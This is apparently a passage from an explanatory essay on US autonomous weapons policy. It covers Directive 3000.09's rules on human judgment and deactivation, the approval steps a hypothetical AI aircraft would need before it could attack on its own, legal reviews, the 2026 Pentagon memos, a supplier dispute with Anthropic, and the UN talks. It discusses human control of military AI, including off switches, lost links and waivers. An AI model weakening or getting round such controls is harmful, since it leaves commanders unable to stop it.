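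The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define the phrase in the glossary or require a human in the loop. An Aegis captain could exercise judgment by deciding which doctrine statements to activate. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, notes that the wording has not changed since 2012, when he led the group that drafted the first edition.

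The directive is more specific about controls. The interface must show the system's status and which actions the operator and the system each perform, and it must give trained operators clear procedures "to activate and deactivate system functions". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) contains the same clause on activation. This clause is the closest the directive comes to requiring separate controls for each function, but a single switch that turned everything off might satisfy it. The directive also sets no time limit for a function to stop.

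A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further operator input. The limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre reads the rule as a ban on fielding autonomous weapons with no bounds in time and space.

Under the 2012 edition, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that lost communications must not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 edition has no separate rule for a lost link, so designers have to work out the answer from more general rules. Jamming and degraded communications count as causes of failure, and designers must minimise the consequences of failure. A weapon that has overrun its limits and can't reach its operator has to break off. But if an approved autonomous weapon has permission to attack for 20 minutes and loses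 its link after one, the rule on time and area would not by itself stop it from attacking for the other 19.

The 2023 edition also made it easier to field weapons that nobody can shut down by hand. Previously, crew-supervised defensive weapons were exempt from the directive's most senior review only if people were located with them. Scharre points out that the new edition drops this condition. If a launcher malfunctions with nobody beside it, the order to stop has to be sent over a data link.

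### The "governable" principle

In February 2020, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the governable principle, engineers must build AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people must be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The 2023 directive applies all five principles to weapons.

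The principle depends on somebody recognising the unintended behaviour. That is reasonable to expect when a gun fires at the wrong ship, but less so when a radar steers the pilot into the eastern valley, because every report the radar makes is true. The principle also doesn't specify who controls the switch.

Britain's Ministry of Defence addresses similar issues in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), a directive for all military AI, not just weapons. It puts into practice five principles that the ministry published in 2022. Four roughly match American principles. None is a direct counterpart to "governable", but the principle on responsibility calls for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. JSP 936 also makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation. British policy rejects weapons that identify,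 select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American one.

### A request to unlock weapon release

The directive divides weapons into two categories that fit the invented aircraft's settings fairly well. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, which corresponds to "act after approval". An autonomous weapon needs no further input once active, which corresponds to "act". Narrowing the type of target doesn't move a weapon from the second category to the first, because an operator who permits attacks on one model of tank has chosen a class, which isn't a selected target under the directive.

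Suppose the pilot finds several mobile missile launchers in a valley and asks permission to let the AI attack any launcher there for the next 20 minutes.

1. The gateway refuses, because "act" is not in the signed file, and tells the pilot that the reviewers have locked it.
2. The commander can't open that lock, but can relax their own limit and allow "act after approval". The pilot can then approve the launchers one at a time.
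3. If the commander still wants "act", the programme office checks whether an earlier approval covers it. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects are exempt from senior review, but hunting launchers in a valley is not that sort of defence.
4. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, together with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research.
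5. Engineers test the new setting, lawyers review it, somebody formally accepts the remaining risk, and crews train with it. Only then do the reviewers sign a new file.

The pilot might get the "act after approval" setting within minutes, but will not get "act" during this flight. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior approvals, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review.

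It is hard to tell how often this process has stopped anything. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon statement from around the time of the 2023 revision, implying that no system had yet needed the senior review. Either no programme had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or any that did had received a waiver. Later statements were more ambiguous. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a provision that would give Congress's defence committees notice of each waiver within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous-weapon waivers among the notable parts of the defence authorisation act for 2026.

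Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review if it has no mode in which it is "intended" to work autonomously. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* reports that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The developer of the invented aircraft could likewise build the "act" setting, declare that nobody intends to use it, and perhaps avoid the review. A single order could then let a crew under attack use a mode that no senior official had examined. Reviewers can prevent this by insisting that the gateway lock the setting or that the developer remove it.

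### Why a review may have to cover every setting

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires most countries, including Britain, to check whether a new weapon's use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but runs an equivalent review. According to the Lieber Institute, these reviews used to deal mainly with hardware and software that stayed the same after fielding.

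On a platform with selectable limits, the crew can change the configuration that the reviewers approved. Reviewers who approve the loosest configuration can't assume that stricter ones are also lawful, because restricting the AI can make its attacks less accurate. Suppose they approved automatic attacks because the AI checks each radar contact with a camera. If the pilot turns off the AI's access to the camera and leaves weapon release on, the AI is more likely to hit a bus, even though it has less authority than before.

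The directive's rules on testing support the same conclusion, although they don't mention selectable settings. They define an "operating state" as a variable or vector that reflects the system's status, and a row of switch positions seems to qualify. Each new or revised state gets its own additional tests when the department's director of testing requires them. Changes to the ways a system can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. Sixteen configurations have 16 × 15 = 240 possible moves between them, while a menu of five has only 20. A short menu therefore saves work on testing both the settings and the moves between them.

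Reviewers could also approve a group of configurations together if they can show that the differences don't affect targeting. For example, it may make no legal difference to a radar-jamming mission whether the route is set to "off" or "recommend". Reviewers would have to argue this case by case.

A Pentagon memo on counter-drone weapons treats the configuration as part of what a review covers, according to the announcement reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Once a weapon has had a safety review for one configuration and use, the armed services must not review that combination again unless a significant change has made it riskier in a new way. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the reviewers have the information they need. The rule against repeat reviews saves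 effort when a second base buys an identical system, but a new setting could count as a new configuration. If each new setting needed a separate ten-day review, sixteen would take 160 days one after another.

Updates make the problem worse. Under the 2023 directive, an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change enough to take it outside the earlier approval. A small software patch might not require a new review, but retraining a network could. The Lieber Institute notes that frequent updates also make it hard to keep the records reviewers rely on.

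### What the January memo changed

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued that this memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment over the use of force.

The memo's public text does not support that. It never mentions Directive 3000.09 or human judgment, and it cancels no directive by name. The memo also has a classified annex, which it describes as covering special initiatives, so the public text may omit relevant provisions.

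The memo did weaken the directive's position in other ways. It orders the department's AI office to bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo's aims, which are mostly about speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo also sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The directive is department policy, not statute, but it reserves waivers of its senior review for the deputy secretary, and the memo does not explain how the board's power fits with that.

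Another instruction calls for the newest commercial AI models to reach the department's users within 30 days of public release. If such a model were part of a weapon, that deadline would leave little time for the tests the directive requires after a change.

President Trump ordered the rewrite of the directive five months later, when he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on 5 June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the department met the resulting 3 September deadline or whether it kept the human-judgment rule.

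Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and Marine veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week after the signing, objecting mainly to the risks to American forces. He argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into hitting an ally or local civilians, because the host country might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. Yearly revisions also complicate selectable limits, since a platform designed around one edition's categories could need new locks under the next.

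### When the supplier sets a limit

Companies that sell general-purpose AI models usually publish rules on how customers may use them, which military users must follow in addition to the other rules. In 2026 the Pentagon had a dispute over such rules with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Human Rights Watch, Anthropic refused to let the department use its products for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of US citizens. The department wanted no such exceptions. The January memo had already called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and for contracts that permit "any lawful use".

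On 27 February, the department rejected Anthropic's terms, and Hegseth ordered that the company be designated a "supply chain risk". OpenAI quickly signed its own deal, and Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI accepted "any lawful use".

The June memorandum then made parts of the government's position general policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), it directs agency heads to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" is inconsistent with the administration's policy. A summary from Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to the government, adds that vendors must not be able to disable, degrade or modify a fielded system without federal knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes that clause as an addition to the Biden-era memorandum that NSPM-11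 replaced.

One argument for supplier limits is that the other limits are weak. The department can waive its own directive or rewrite it in 90 days, and "any lawful use" allows everything that Congress and treaties have not forbidden. A contract with an outside company is harder for the department to change alone. The supplier may also know more about the product. The Lieber Institute points out that the government cannot examine algorithms as thoroughly when they are proprietary, so if a company doubts that its model can tell a soldier from a farmer, it may be the only party with the evidence. Human Rights Watch says it would be difficult to hold operators or developers responsible for what such a weapon did.

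However, a company is not in the chain of command, and voters cannot remove it. Its terms may also be unclear when a crew has to rely on them. As Human Rights Watch describes it, Anthropic's limit applied to weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. That limit should not apply to a ship's defences in automatic mode, because the captain activated them and the crew can stop them, but a company lawyer might disagree during a crisis. An aircraft that uses software from three suppliers would have to meet the strictest limits across all three sets of terms.

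The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Silicon Valley can’t own the Pentagon’s kill switch* argues that the government must have the contractual and technical power to stop AI that a mission depends on, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier one, and keep essential operations running if its relationship with the vendor fails. This is a narrower demand than freedom from all supplier limits.

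The argument for these powers is strong. Reviewers approve a particular version, and their approval means little if the supplier can replace it overnight. A pilot should also not have to worry that the supplier will turn off the radar over a contract dispute. But these powers are compatible with limits that the supplier and the government agree on before deployment. A contract could ban the use of a model in autonomous weapons without giving the supplier a way to switch it off in flight.

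Freezing a version keeps its faults, and restoring an earlier one brings old faults back. Under the vendor clause, a supplier that discovered a dangerous flaw would have to report it and wait for approval before disabling or changing the fielded system, so the government needs an official who can approve an urgent fix at any hour. These powers also depend on where the software runs. If the model is on the supplier's computers, a contract can forbid the supplier to turn it off but can't physically stop it from doing so. If the government has its own copy aboard the aircraft, losing the supplier mostly means losing updates.

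### The Geneva talks

A treaty could set limits that neither a supplier nor a defence department could waive alone. The main forum for one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. Its review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding.

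The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations.

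The agreement sets a timetable for writing rules, so it does not yet require anyone to build an off switch or limit where a weapon may attack. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that the work should help distinguish the weapons that states ought to ban from those they could permit under regulation. The Red Cross wants bans on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

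The second ban would prevent the developer of the invented aircraft from offering one setting, because automatic attacks on people would be illegal at every level of the table. Under the 2023 American directive, senior officials can approve such attacks. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to apply, because states would have to agree how predictable a learned system must be, and in which of its configurations. According to the Cyprus Mail, some observers and former military officials think states should be ready to consider negotiating outside the convention and its consensus rule. That would allow stricter rules but would probably leave out the countries that build most of the weapons.
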